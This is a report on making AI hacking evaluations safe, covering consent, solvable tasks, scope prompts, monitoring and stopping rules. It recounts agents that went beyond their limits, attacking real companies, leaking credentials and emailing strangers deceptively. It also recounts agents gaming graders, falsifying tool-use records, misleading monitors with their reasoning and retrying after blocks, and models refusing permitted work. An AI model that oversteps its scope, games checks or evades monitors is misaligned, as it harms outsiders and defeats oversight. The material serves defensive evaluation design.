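The suspension is a blunt measure, since it also stops tests that only need to read public pages. It may still be reasonable for a while, because Anthropic's cases came from several kinds of activity and the company had no proven way to tell which live tests its monitors covered. But the suspension applies to evaluations, and some of the reported cases came from internal use, where staff were giving Claude ordinary work.

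### A university network with the owner's permission

Researchers have also let agents attack real systems with the owners' consent. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had agents and people look for weaknesses in the computer science networks of a large research university. Penetration testing is an authorised attack meant to find flaws so that the owner can repair them. The networks had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, seven of them open to the public internet.

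Ten professionals each received $2,000, an account with a student's level of access, and ten hours to work. The agents worked from the same kind of machine. Six of the systems already existed, and the researchers built the seventh, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising agent assigns tasks to several sub-agents at once, and a separate component checks their findings before submission. The researchers ran two versions, one using only GPT-5 and the other using a mixture of models. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

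The university's existing policy on reporting security flaws set out what testers were allowed to do and banned seriously disruptive or destructive actions. The researchers limited the scope to the listed sections of the network, excluding outside suppliers and cloud companies even where the university used them. Unsafe actions included anything that could permanently delete data, interrupt a service, lock users out or deceive people.

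A member of the research team watched each agent at all times and could end the session by stopping the agent, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. These observers were computer science students with security experience and training from the university's IT staff. Meanwhile, a member of the IT department watched the network for trouble. The researchers saw no out-of-scope or unsafe activity by any agent or person, and the university fixed all the flaws before publication.

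#### How the agents performed

Participants earned points for each flaw's technical difficulty and its seriousness. Seriousness ran from 1 point for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. For difficulty, a participant who exploited a flaw earned *D* + *E*, where *D* is the difficulty of detecting the flaw and *E* is the difficulty of exploiting it. A participant who only confirmed that the flaw existed earned *D* − 0.2*E*. If *D* and *E* were both 5, exploiting the flaw earned 10 difficulty points and only confirming it earned 4.

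This rule measures attacking skill well, since confirming a flaw is often much easier than exploiting it. On a live network, it also rewards participants for going further into real systems. A tester who copies the design would give an agent working for a score a reason to exploit a flaw that it could safely have reported.

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall with 95.2 points, behind one professional with 111.4 and ahead of the other nine. It submitted 11 findings, of which 82% were valid. The GPT-5 version scored 53.2. It also submitted 11 findings, but only 55% were valid. It cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with $59 for the mixed version.

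On artificial tasks, GPT-5 performed about equally well in ARTEMIS and CyAgent, an older scaffold, but on the live university network it did much better in ARTEMIS. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, it succeeded 48.6% of the time in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals, while CyAgent with GPT-5 came last with 19.4 points. ARTEMIS's planning and note-taking were of much use only on the large, untidy network. Each system had only one scored run there, so the exact size of the gap on that network is unreliable.

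Some findings also depended on neglected systems that someone building a test copy might not think to include. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server whose web page would not load in modern browsers, while the people who tried it gave up for that reason. But ARTEMIS had trouble with programs that need a mouse and a screen, and it missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found through such a program.

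The network was less realistic in one important way, because the IT staff knew about the test and manually approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues therefore did not measure whether the agents could get past real defenders. AISI's ranges without defenders had the same weakness, so permission to attack a live network does not by itself remove it.

Refusals were also an unreliable safeguard. Claude Code and another existing system, MAPTA, refused the task, but ARTEMIS met no refusals despite using the same underlying models. The researchers attribute this to ARTEMIS's scaffolding and prompts.

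### Agents with email accounts

AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit group Sage, gives several agents their own computers and email accounts, sets them a goal and streams their work online. It is more an open-ended demonstration than a scored test. By the organisers' count, Claude agents there sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks in 2025. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up details, and few reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

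On Christmas Day 2025, the agents' goal was to perform random acts of kindness. They sent thank-you emails to well-known programmers, including Rob Pike, one of the creators of the Go programming language. Pike objected angrily in public. In response, the organisers instructed the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

The emails did far less harm than an attack on someone's software could have done. But the organisers had made a mistake similar to Anthropic's with the police form. They gave agents a way to contact anyone and a goal that contacting strangers would help them reach, and prohibited such emails only after somebody complained. The live stream didn't prevent this because it let people watch the agents work but didn't require anyone to approve an email before it was sent.

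### Consent, approval, reversibility and luck

| Test | Had the people affected agreed? | Check on outside actions | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's July tests | No | Instructions that did not cover internet use | A maintainer's refusal, a cautious user and a security alert |
| Anthropic's random web pages | No | Instructions that did not cover forms | The police website's spam filter |
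| Lin and colleagues | The network's owner had | An observer able to end the run, and IT staff watching the network | Supervision and agreed limits, with no scope violations |
| AI Village | No | No approval of each email | Mostly invented addresses, and harmless messages |

The university test avoided trouble even though its agents had internet access. ARTEMIS could search the web, and at one point it looked up known flaws in a product, so it could have done some of what AISI's agents did. The clearest differences were that the owner of the targets had agreed to the attack and that people who could stop it were watching.

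Besides making the test fair, the owner's consent meant that the university could tell the researchers which machines to avoid, watch the effects from its end, and repair the flaws afterwards. Someone who doesn't know that a test is happening can't do any of this in time. But the university could consent only for its own machines, not for its suppliers, which is a good reason for leaving suppliers out of scope. Students and staff who relied on the network had not individually agreed either, so the ban on disruptive actions had to protect them.

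Testers can't get consent from every owner when a test uses random websites. They can still limit the agent to what any visitor may do without imposing on anyone, which usually means reading.

Human approval can protect people who haven't agreed to take part, but only if the person approving sees each action before it takes effect and is willing to say no. In the GPT-4 test, a researcher carried out each of the model's actions by hand and still sent the TaskRabbit worker a lie. Lin and colleagues' observers did not approve each step. They could end a run, which works for a slow or visible problem but may come too late to stop a single message. Requiring approval only for actions that reach an outsider, such as sending an email or proposing a code change, would take much less staff time than checking everything. It would have caught the police tip and the fake reviewers if the agent had no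 other way to send them.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on what it does to other people. AISI and GitHub could remove the malicious proposal and the fake accounts, but nobody could restore the time the maintainer had spent on them or make someone forget an email. If the maintainer had accepted the code and users had installed it, deleting it from the project would not have removed it from their computers. Testers can reverse most actions on their own machines but very little on anyone else's. They should therefore work out before the run how they would undo each permitted action, and require approval for any that they have no good way to undo.

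The outcomes were mild partly because of luck. The maintainer was careful, the tip looked like spam, and the AI Village agents guessed addresses badly. The testers had arranged none of this and could not count on it happening again. A more capable agent would probably find real addresses and write a more convincing tip.

Luck may also help explain the university's clean record. The main comparison had only eight agent runs, and three produced no findings. If each run had a 21% chance of going out of scope, the rate Mythos 5 showed at AISI, there would still be about a 15% chance that all eight stayed in scope. The agents of 2025 were also less capable than those of July 2026. The supervision is still worth copying because it gave the researchers a way to stop an agent that went wrong, but they never had to use it in that study.

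## Setting a task that can be solved within its limits

Testers control the task, although they can't arrange for a careful maintainer or a spam filter. An agent that can finish its task with the tools and targets it was given has less reason to look elsewhere. If the task can't be completed within its limits, an agent that keeps trying can succeed only by breaking one.

### Tasks without a permitted solution

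Suppose the tester forgets to connect the freight company's payroll database, which holds the flag, to the other machines. The agent then can't get the flag by attacking the three computers it can reach. A human contractor would call and ask, but the agent usually has nobody to ask, and its score depends on finding the flag. If it keeps working, it will run out of ideas inside the range and start examining systems outside it, such as the package service or the program that marks its answer.

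According to METR, ExploitGym, the benchmark in OpenAI's July test, led agents to the package service in particular because its tasks concern flaws in existing software. A stuck agent often thinks of downloading another version of the program or looking up how to attack it, and agents got software from the package service.

According to OpenAI, no model had correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the different tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

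A task that no model has solved may still be solvable, just too hard for the models that tried it. In the published benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that the best model solved 157 tasks within two hours, but all their runs together solved 239.

Some tasks that count as solved may be impossible to solve in the intended way. METR reports that ExploitGym's developers think 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the assigned flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that remained unsolved. OpenAI checked only the flag, so solutions by another route still counted. If the estimate is right, models must have solved at least 70 of these tasks that way.

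Models differ in what they do when a task looks hopeless. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 often decided a flaw couldn't be exploited and stopped early. It averaged 14 minutes per task and solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 averaged 67 minutes and solved 15. In a few runs, agents that reached the same conclusion looked for a different flaw instead. Stopping is safer when an agent has live access, but a benchmark that scores only success gives no credit for it.

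### Longer runs and misleading prompts

OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the message board and the attack on Hugging Face as they reasoned more. To measure their full ability, it had let some agents reason far more than its public products allow. Task difficulty may explain part of this pattern, since harder tasks tend to take more reasoning. A longer run also gives an agent more chances to find a way out.

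Shorter runs would reduce the risk but hide some of a strong model's ability. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first 30 minutes, while Claude Mythos Preview kept solving tasks well past two hours. A tester could start with short runs and extend only those in which the agent is still making progress within the scope.

In AISI's July test, faulty prompts made some tasks look impossible. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), which cites AISI's technical report, says agents on the harder range sometimes received the other range's instructions. The comment also quotes an instruction to agents not to give up if their first approach failed. That advice is sensible for a hard task but risky when the agent believes every permitted approach will fail.

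AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but it says the faulty prompts explain only part of what happened. In some runs, the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended and still behaved the same way. Correct prompts would therefore probably have reduced the misconduct but not ended it.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a separate accident, in which a wrong setting had made a hacking task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

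### What models learn from broken tasks

A model may have learned to tamper with its surroundings before the test begins. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to publish a post on an imitation social media site and make its "updated" time show a particular value. The site had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to change the post. It received a reward for this, which made similar behaviour more likely.

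Anthropic says that training tasks contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour when a model can cheat on them, or can solve them only by cheating. To study this, it trained a model on 80 real training environments that were open to cheating. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training misbehaved less, and so did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment is good evidence about tasks that allow cheating, but weaker evidence about impossible tasks, because it did not isolate their effect.

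Such faults are common. During a month-long freeze in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its active training environments for problems including cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings. A tester who receives a finished model can't undo what it learned from faulty environments, so even a solvable task needs a secure sandbox.

### Checking that a solution exists

Anthropic asks its outside testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. AISI is adding checks that its tasks are solvable by the intended route, which is a stricter condition. The freight company task might be solvable for anyone with the mail server's manual, but not for an agent that can't download it.

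The tester should carry out a known solution from the agent's own machine, with the agent's permissions and under the same network rules. She should also check that the prompt matches the range, because wrong instructions can make a solvable task look impossible.

Wang and colleagues could not check every ExploitGym task this way, because exploits for real flaws are hard to write. Some of their Linux kernel tasks come from a collection of flaws with known exploits, and a tester could use only those. But a known exploit may be online, where an agent with web access can find it. Wang and colleagues see the lack of complete solutions as some protection against this. Dropping every unproven task would also remove many of the hardest ones, from which testers may learn the most about a new model.

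A reasonable compromise is to run unproven tasks only in a sealed sandbox with no shared services, and to reserve any live access for tasks with a confirmed solution.

It also helps to give the agent an acceptable way to stop. In Anthropic's January incident, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. In the prompt, the tester can invite the agent to report that it found no permitted solution, and she can score such reports separately from ordinary failures. Some models might then give up too easily, but she can detect that by including tasks she knows are solvable.

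### Answers online and in leftover files

Even a solvable task can fail as a test if the agent has an easier way to score. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. They distinguish two forms of reward hacking: solution contamination, in which a model finds information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, in which it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring.

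| Benchmark | What models did | Kind of cheating | Share of runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read or installed newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the tests | Grader gaming | At least 0.2% |
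| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed the target server instead of exploiting the assigned flaw | Grader gaming | At least 4.8% |

The effect on a score can be much larger. LayerLens, an evaluation company, reports in its post *The Setup Shapes the Score* that models had retrieved public walkthroughs in 37.1% of successful Cybench runs. Counting only successes without a walkthrough lowered the success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. About 15% of all runs therefore succeeded with a walkthrough, compared with CAISI's minimum of 0.3%. The two figures may come from different models, settings and ways of counting, so neither is a general rate for Cybench.

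In SWE-bench, a model must repair bugs in real open-source projects. The projects' developers have usually fixed those bugs since, so a newer copy of the code may contain the answer. Blocking websites is not enough if the agent can install that copy with a package manager. The answer may also already be in the sandbox, in the project's version history (the stored record of changes to its code). OpenAI says most cheating involves finding answers on public websites or in version history. Testers can prevent this by deleting every later change from the agent's copy and limiting the package service to versions that existed when the bug was reported.

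Encrypting a benchmark's answers doesn't fully protect them, since Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted the answers to BrowseComp. If a benchmark needs the live web, testers can't remove everything published about it, but they can block the pages they know about, search the transcripts for others, and rerun the affected questions.

The same problem arises without an internet connection if the agent can still reach a reference answer. OpenAI once asked an agent to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it, and received full credit. Keeping the reference on a separate machine that returns only test results would make copying harder, provided the agent can't break into that machine.

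Evaluators can address grader gaming by checking how the agent got its result. Wang and colleagues had two AI judges review successful ExploitGym runs and sent disagreements to human reviewers. On 58 runs that researchers had also labelled, one judge agreed with the researchers every time and the other agreed on 56. Claude Mythos Preview captured 8% more flags than GPT-5.5 but had 31% more successes by the assigned route, so the judging changed the comparison between the models. The drawback is that agents may try to fool the judge. In OpenAI's July test, agents wrongly expected a judge and spent days trying to fool it.

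In AISI's study of cheating, every model sometimes tried to cheat on the hacking tasks. Common methods included searching for solutions online, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability. But a more capable model can do more damage when it cheats.

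Cheating that would only invalidate a score in a sealed sandbox can harm people outside the test when the agent has live access. For example, a crash that would only produce a false success on an imitation server would interrupt a service people use if the server were real.

### How to state the scope

Anthropic now asks testers to name the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries in every prompt. It recommends writing a boundary as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a claim about the environment ("You do not have internet access").

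Telling an agent that it has no internet access doesn't forbid it from going online. If a misconfiguration leaves a connection open, an agent that finds it has no rule against using it. The agent also has a reason to mistake the connection for part of the simulation. In the tests at Irregular, Claude may have explained away signs of the real internet to keep believing in the simulation. Anthropic calls this motivated reasoning, though its finding was preliminary.

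An instruction still applies if a mistake in the network settings leaves a connection open, but it can have gaps. An agent told not to access the internet might not treat fetching a web page through a package service as internet access. Listing what is allowed and prohibiting everything else is safer than listing every forbidden action.

For the freight company range, a prompt could say: "You may attack only the four computers listed below. You should not access the internet or contact anyone. Use the package service only to install software. If you cannot find the flag within these limits, stop and report what you tried." The tester still has to block the internet connection, because the agent might disobey.

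OpenAI's July test suggests that threatening to fail an agent is a poor substitute for setting limits. METR says the prompt included a clear instruction to use only the assigned flaw and a warning that agents would fail otherwise. The agents discussed this rule at length and worked hard to get around it. The warning may have encouraged them to think about what the scorer could detect.

Telling a model not to cheat can work well, but it isn't reliable. The blog post *Evaluation Exploitation in Codex CLI Workflows* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding one sentence that forbade models to misuse public test answers cut the rate of misuse from 100% to 8.3%. *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (2025) tested seven models on a quiz, 25 times each, and found that a ban on cheating did not always prevent it.

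### Whether instructions change what a test measures

In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its production instructions and tooling could together cut out-of-scope attacks to less than 1% of the baseline. Because the two were combined, the result doesn't show how much the wording of the instructions contributed. OpenAI attributes the reduction to the ChatGPT set-up in one passage of its report and to the Codex set-up in another.

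Even a large reduction may not be enough in a large test. A 99% cut in the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would still leave about seven, and a single agent's request for help had been enough to start the main message board.

Whether these instructions spoil a measurement depends on what the tester wants to know. If the tester wants to know whether a model can exploit an assigned flaw, an attack on Hugging Face does not help answer that, so forbidding it makes the result more accurate. NIST, the US standards institute that includes CAISI, argues that an unintended solution can invalidate a measurement even when the model broke no stated rule. Clear limits bring the rules closer to what the tester meant to measure.

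A tester who wants to know what an unrestricted attacker could do has more reason to worry, because such an attacker would use any flaw available. Wang and colleagues regard flags captured through unassigned flaws as an important sign of ability. The tester can keep this information by permitting any attack on the simulated target and recording which flaw the agent used. The limits then need to rule out only attacks on real outsiders and on the test's own infrastructure.

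General warnings about harm could also make a model refuse permitted attacks. Wang and colleagues recorded 36 refusals from GPT-5.4 and 23 from GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, even with the safety filters off. A prompt that clearly authorises attacks on named machines and forbids all others may lower the score less than a general warning. The tester can check this by running the same solvable tasks in a sealed sandbox with and without the limits, and comparing only the successes that stayed in scope.

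Instructions matter most when the tester wants to know whether a model would respect unstated limits. An explicit prohibition would change the behaviour she is studying, so she needs some runs without one. Those runs should use simulated outsiders, because the agent may cross the limits.

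## Monitoring a test and stopping it

Because an agent may ignore even a clear instruction, a tester also has to monitor what it does. On the freight company range, she could read the transcripts after the runs end. She could have a program follow each run and alert her when the agent contacts a machine that isn't on her list. Or a program could check each action before the scaffolding carries it out and block any outside the scope.

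### Reading, alerting and blocking

Reading transcripts after a run gives the fullest view because the reader has the whole run and can compare it with others, but it is slow. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed 212,840 messages from the 122 runs of its July test, first with automated screening and then by hand. AISI has since released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Any harm in a run has already happened by the time someone reads the transcript, so the tester can only warn the people affected and repair the set-up before the next run.

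Whoever reads the logs may also need a model that doesn't refuse to analyze attacks. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) includes an account, which it lists as preliminary, of Hugging Face's investigators using AI agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 events. In that account, the guardrails of leading models blocked the analysis, so the investigators used GLM 5.2, a model with downloadable weights.

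An alert during a run goes to a person on duty, who can check what the agent is doing and decide whether to stop it. Harm can still occur before they decide. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents posted Hugging Face's live credentials on their message board within 29 minutes of uploading the malicious dataset, and an email to a stranger takes effect even faster.

A blocking monitor checks each proposed action itself and alerts a person afterwards. Outsiders are at risk only from actions that the monitor wrongly allows, but an agent that keeps running can try again. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, denies a dangerous action, tells the agent why, and lets it continue. When Anthropic replayed parts of its incidents with auto mode on, Claude Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again, while Claude Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. If a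 monitor catches 90% of attempts and an agent makes ten independent attempts, there is about a 65% chance that at least one gets through. Ending the task at the first block prevents these retries.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives another reason not to report a monitor's findings to the agent. An agent that knows about the monitoring may change its behaviour, which spoils the measurement. The paper recommends sending the findings to a human through a separate channel and protecting the monitor and its records from interference. OpenAI's July test shows why that protection matters, because the secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

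### How long detection took

| Test | Start of the outside activity | How the tester found out | Delay | End of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July test | Agents reached the internet on 8 July | A security alert on 19 July | About 11.5 days | Staff began stopping runs 5.5 hours after the alert |
| AISI's July test | 25 July | A security alert on 28 July | About 3 days | Staff ended all runs within about an hour of the alert |
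| Anthropic's earliest case | January 2026 | A search of old transcripts in August | About 7 months | The run had ended when the agent used up its token budget |

The table measures OpenAI's delay from the first time agents are known to have reached the internet after the company rebuilt its package service. They had also reached it in May. Two days before the alert, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in there had affected OpenAI's data, apparently unaware that its own agents were responsible.

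AISI's team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert. It then stopped all related evaluations, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to the most capable models. In the most serious run, the agent had sent malicious code and messages to real people before the team responded.

In Anthropic's January case, the agent accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the evaluation program prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. If the program had responded to the first attempt by stopping, or at least by alerting someone, the run could have ended before the break-in.

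### What general security monitoring noticed

General security monitoring detected the activity at OpenAI and AISI. Such monitoring checks an organisation's own systems for signs of an intruder, including network scans, odd use of logins and unusual data transfers. OpenAI's tool detected a scan in June and unusual activity by accounts connected with the package service in July. AISI's monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network.

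These tools mainly protect the organisation that runs them. An agent that attacks an outside party through ordinary web requests may produce none of these signs. The decisive alert at OpenAI came from activity inside its own systems, not from the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's incidents occurred during tests in an environment built by another company, so Anthropic's own security tools were even less likely to detect them.

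All three organisations had some monitoring, but too little of it covered tests. OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on staff using its models for coding, not on research workloads. Anthropic says its spring security effort missed evaluations, especially outside evaluations. AISI acknowledges that dedicated monitoring of the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. By November, AISI had developed and deployed monitoring during evaluations, according to Järviniemi and colleagues.

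A monitor built for a test can use information that a general security tool lacks, such as which machines the agent may attack and whether the run should have internet access. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give the monitor the scope of the exercise and have it watch the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* also recommends keeping network records and transcripts good enough to reveal a breach of scope promptly.

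Network records are valuable partly because they don't depend on the agent's own account. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says agents in OpenAI's July test learned to falsify records of their tool use, so that the transcripts no longer matched their actions. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Either way, testers can compare the transcript with a record collected outside the sandbox.

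### Why hacking tests are hard to monitor

On the freight company range, the agent is supposed to break into a mail server. Running the same commands on a stranger's mail server would be a crime, so a monitor that looks only for hacking can't distinguish the authorized attack from the criminal one.

The passages Willison quotes from AISI's technical report, INC-2026-07-28-01, show that an agent's technique is little guide to whether its actions are allowed. The agent tampered with software, invented a supporter and sent deceptive emails. A cyber range could permit all of this against fictional employees, but here it was forbidden because the recipients were real. According to the report, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that they were real.

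Anthropic tested two existing monitors on its first three incidents, and they failed in opposite ways. The cyber classifiers used on its public models would have stopped every run within the first 7,000 tokens, before the agent had done anything wrong, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Even when Anthropic scored only the agents' actions, the classifiers flagged more than 40% of turns, so using them would have made the test impossible.

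Auto mode was more selective and would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's attack looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag task, and auto mode had instructions not to block intended activity in such tasks. Loosening a monitor enough to permit hacking can therefore also let a real attack through.

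A clear list of permitted targets makes violations much easier to detect. If the freight company range is meant to be offline, any connection beyond it is a violation, and a simple rule can detect that without judging the agent's intentions. The rule has to apply at the outer edge of the range, because an agent may reach the internet through a machine it is allowed to attack.

A rule that flags any contact with outside websites is less useful when agents have live access. AISI's agents were allowed to download tools from the open internet, so such contact was not in itself suspicious. A monitor would have had to tell a download from a fake review or a malicious proposal. When an evaluation of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic says it will work with the outside tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that go outside the test's scope.

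There may still be time to stop an attack after the agent finds a real target. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent worked on the simulated target for about 1,800 actions. It found the real company at action 1,816 and began downloading users' email addresses at action 1,841. A live monitor that recognised the company as out of scope would have had 25 actions in which to stop the run before the download began.

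### Reasoning that misleads a monitor

A model's written reasoning can reveal a plan before the model carries it out, but it can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's account of a simulation. The monitor did much better when it could not see the reasoning.

Removing a model's reasoning from the transcript can make a monitor miss an attack. The monitor caught the internal research model's attack mainly because that model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. The tool calls and results alone did not lead the monitor to flag the attack. In another incident, though, Anthropic could have missed the problem by trusting the reasoning.

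A monitor also can't count on an agent to mention the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed AISI's incident in simulation. Of the runs in which a model continued its attack, only 11% to 57%, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

One sensible response is to use two readers, one with the agent's reasoning and one without, and investigate if either raises a concern. In another result from Anthropic, fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw single tool results from the incident, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the agent had been during its run. A reader without the agent's long explanation may therefore judge the evidence better, although two readers cost more and will probably raise more false alarms.

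### False alarms and coverage

Anthropic doesn't use its public cyber classifiers or auto mode in hacking tests because they flag too much. *Safe AI Evaluation* notes that closer monitoring also takes more computation, storage and human review. Anthropic's announcement of its new blocking classifier and OpenAI's technical report give no false-alarm rates or costs for the new systems, so outsiders can't yet judge how much useful testing those systems will interrupt.

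Even a low false-alarm rate matters when a test run is long. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000, and each flag ends the run. If the errors are independent, a harmless run of 2,000 actions has about an 18% chance of ending early. At one error in 1,000 actions, the chance is about 86%.

These interruptions can also distort the score. A model that keeps making progress for many hours has more chances to trigger a false alarm than one that gives up early. If the tester counts every interrupted run as a failure, she will underestimate the persistent model, which may be the more dangerous one. She should report interrupted runs separately and, where possible, pause a run instead of ending it, so that a false alarm only delays the run. The simulated targets must stay available during the pause, or the agent may be unable to solve the task when it resumes.

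Frequent false alarms may also make people less careful. In a related case, Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some of its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

A monitor can't detect problems in runs it doesn't cover. *Embedded Assessments* warns that some activity may be exempt from monitoring, or that sorting rules may send high-risk activity to a weaker monitor. Developers don't currently disclose what share of their internal agent activity they monitor. The paper proposes that outside evaluators check this coverage, including for evaluation runs, and measure how much detection improves with access to an agent's reasoning.

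### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI could have stopped its agents before the attack on Hugging Face. When a network scan set off an alert on 27 June, responders traced it to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Two days later, agents ran their first confirmed commands on the package service.

The alert on 27 June was accurate, and staff understood much of what had caused it, but they had no clear duty to stop the run. OpenAI's report does not give their reasons for letting it continue. They may have thought a network scan was normal for a hacking test. Without a rule agreed in advance, the person on duty has to weigh an uncertain danger against the obvious disruption to a large evaluation.

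Agents also did more damage between the decisive alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and 17:37, when OpenAI began stopping the runs. They read the 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. OpenAI linked the alert to the hacking test only after investigating, so a rule to stop would have helped only if responders could quickly identify which runs to stop.

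Staffing may matter too. 27 June and 19 July both fell on weekends, and AISI's out-of-scope activity began on a Saturday. The published accounts don't say this delayed anyone, but long automated runs continue outside office hours, so someone has to be available to stop them.

### The new stopping rules

Anthropic's new classifier looks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to probe a test environment aggressively or escape from it. When it detects one of these, it automatically blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Outside testers of Anthropic's unreleased models must also end an exercise when their monitor finds that a run has left its scope.

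Anthropic reports that its live blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. But the company built the monitors after those incidents, knowing what they had to catch, so they could do worse on new kinds of misconduct.

Under OpenAI's new rule, people still decide whether to stop a test, but OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Monitors examine the agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI is also working on a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

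The rule would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June if the alert had counted as severe enough to trigger it. The responders had confirmed that the scan and the message board were real, so they could not have dismissed the alert as false and would have had to pause the run even if they thought the activity was harmless. OpenAI is still defining which behaviour belongs at each level of severity, and a rule that applies only to the highest level could leave out an early sign like a network scan.

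Thirty minutes is short compared with the days OpenAI's agents spent online before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. It does not give the exact time, so it is unclear whether the page would have come before the agents took over the Modal customer's application on 9 July. Like Anthropic's result, OpenAI's comes from a test on an incident the company had already studied.

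An agent can take a harmful action in much less than thirty minutes. If notifying a person takes half an hour and the decision takes another half hour, the agent can have an hour to continue. Testers can block clear violations automatically and send ambiguous cases to a person. After an ambiguous alert in a sealed sandbox, the tester may reasonably let the run continue and watch it more closely. If the agent has live access, the tester should pause the run first, because the agent could harm a stranger while the tester watches.

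### Who can stop a run, and how

The person who receives an alert should have the authority to stop the run without asking the team that wants its results. OpenAI now lets staff who respond to its most severe alerts end the relevant experiments. It is also clarifying who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. The restart decision matters because OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July when the leaders responsible did not understand the significance of the agents' message board.

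Testers should be able to stop a test without the agent's cooperation. In one of Anthropic's replays, a forceful note from the operator stopped Opus 4.7 from contacting the real company again. But in Järviniemi and colleagues' replays, Mythos 5 sometimes continued despite an explicit statement in its notes not to attack. *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends controls that stop unsafe activity directly once a predefined condition is met.

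Stopping a large test can also take longer than ending one program. OpenAI began stopping active runs on 19 July and had fully blocked new ones by the next day. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version. The company is developing tools that can find and halt evaluations by the type of workload, agent or task.

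Ending a run doesn't remove what the agent left behind. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages. The day before, agents from a different internal model in a separate evaluation had found key material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. Before restarting a test, staff therefore need to replace exposed credentials and remove the accounts, files and programs that the stopped agents created.

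## What the results and incidents show about a model

After the freight company runs, the tester has a score, transcripts and perhaps a record of something the agent did outside the range. She may want to know what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what the released version would do with its safeguards on. The same run may be good evidence for one of these questions and almost useless for another.

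### Ability, tendency and the released version

UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* separates capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it will misbehave when given the chance. One success can prove that a model has an ability, but its tendency to misbehave is a rate that holds only for the conditions in which it was measured.

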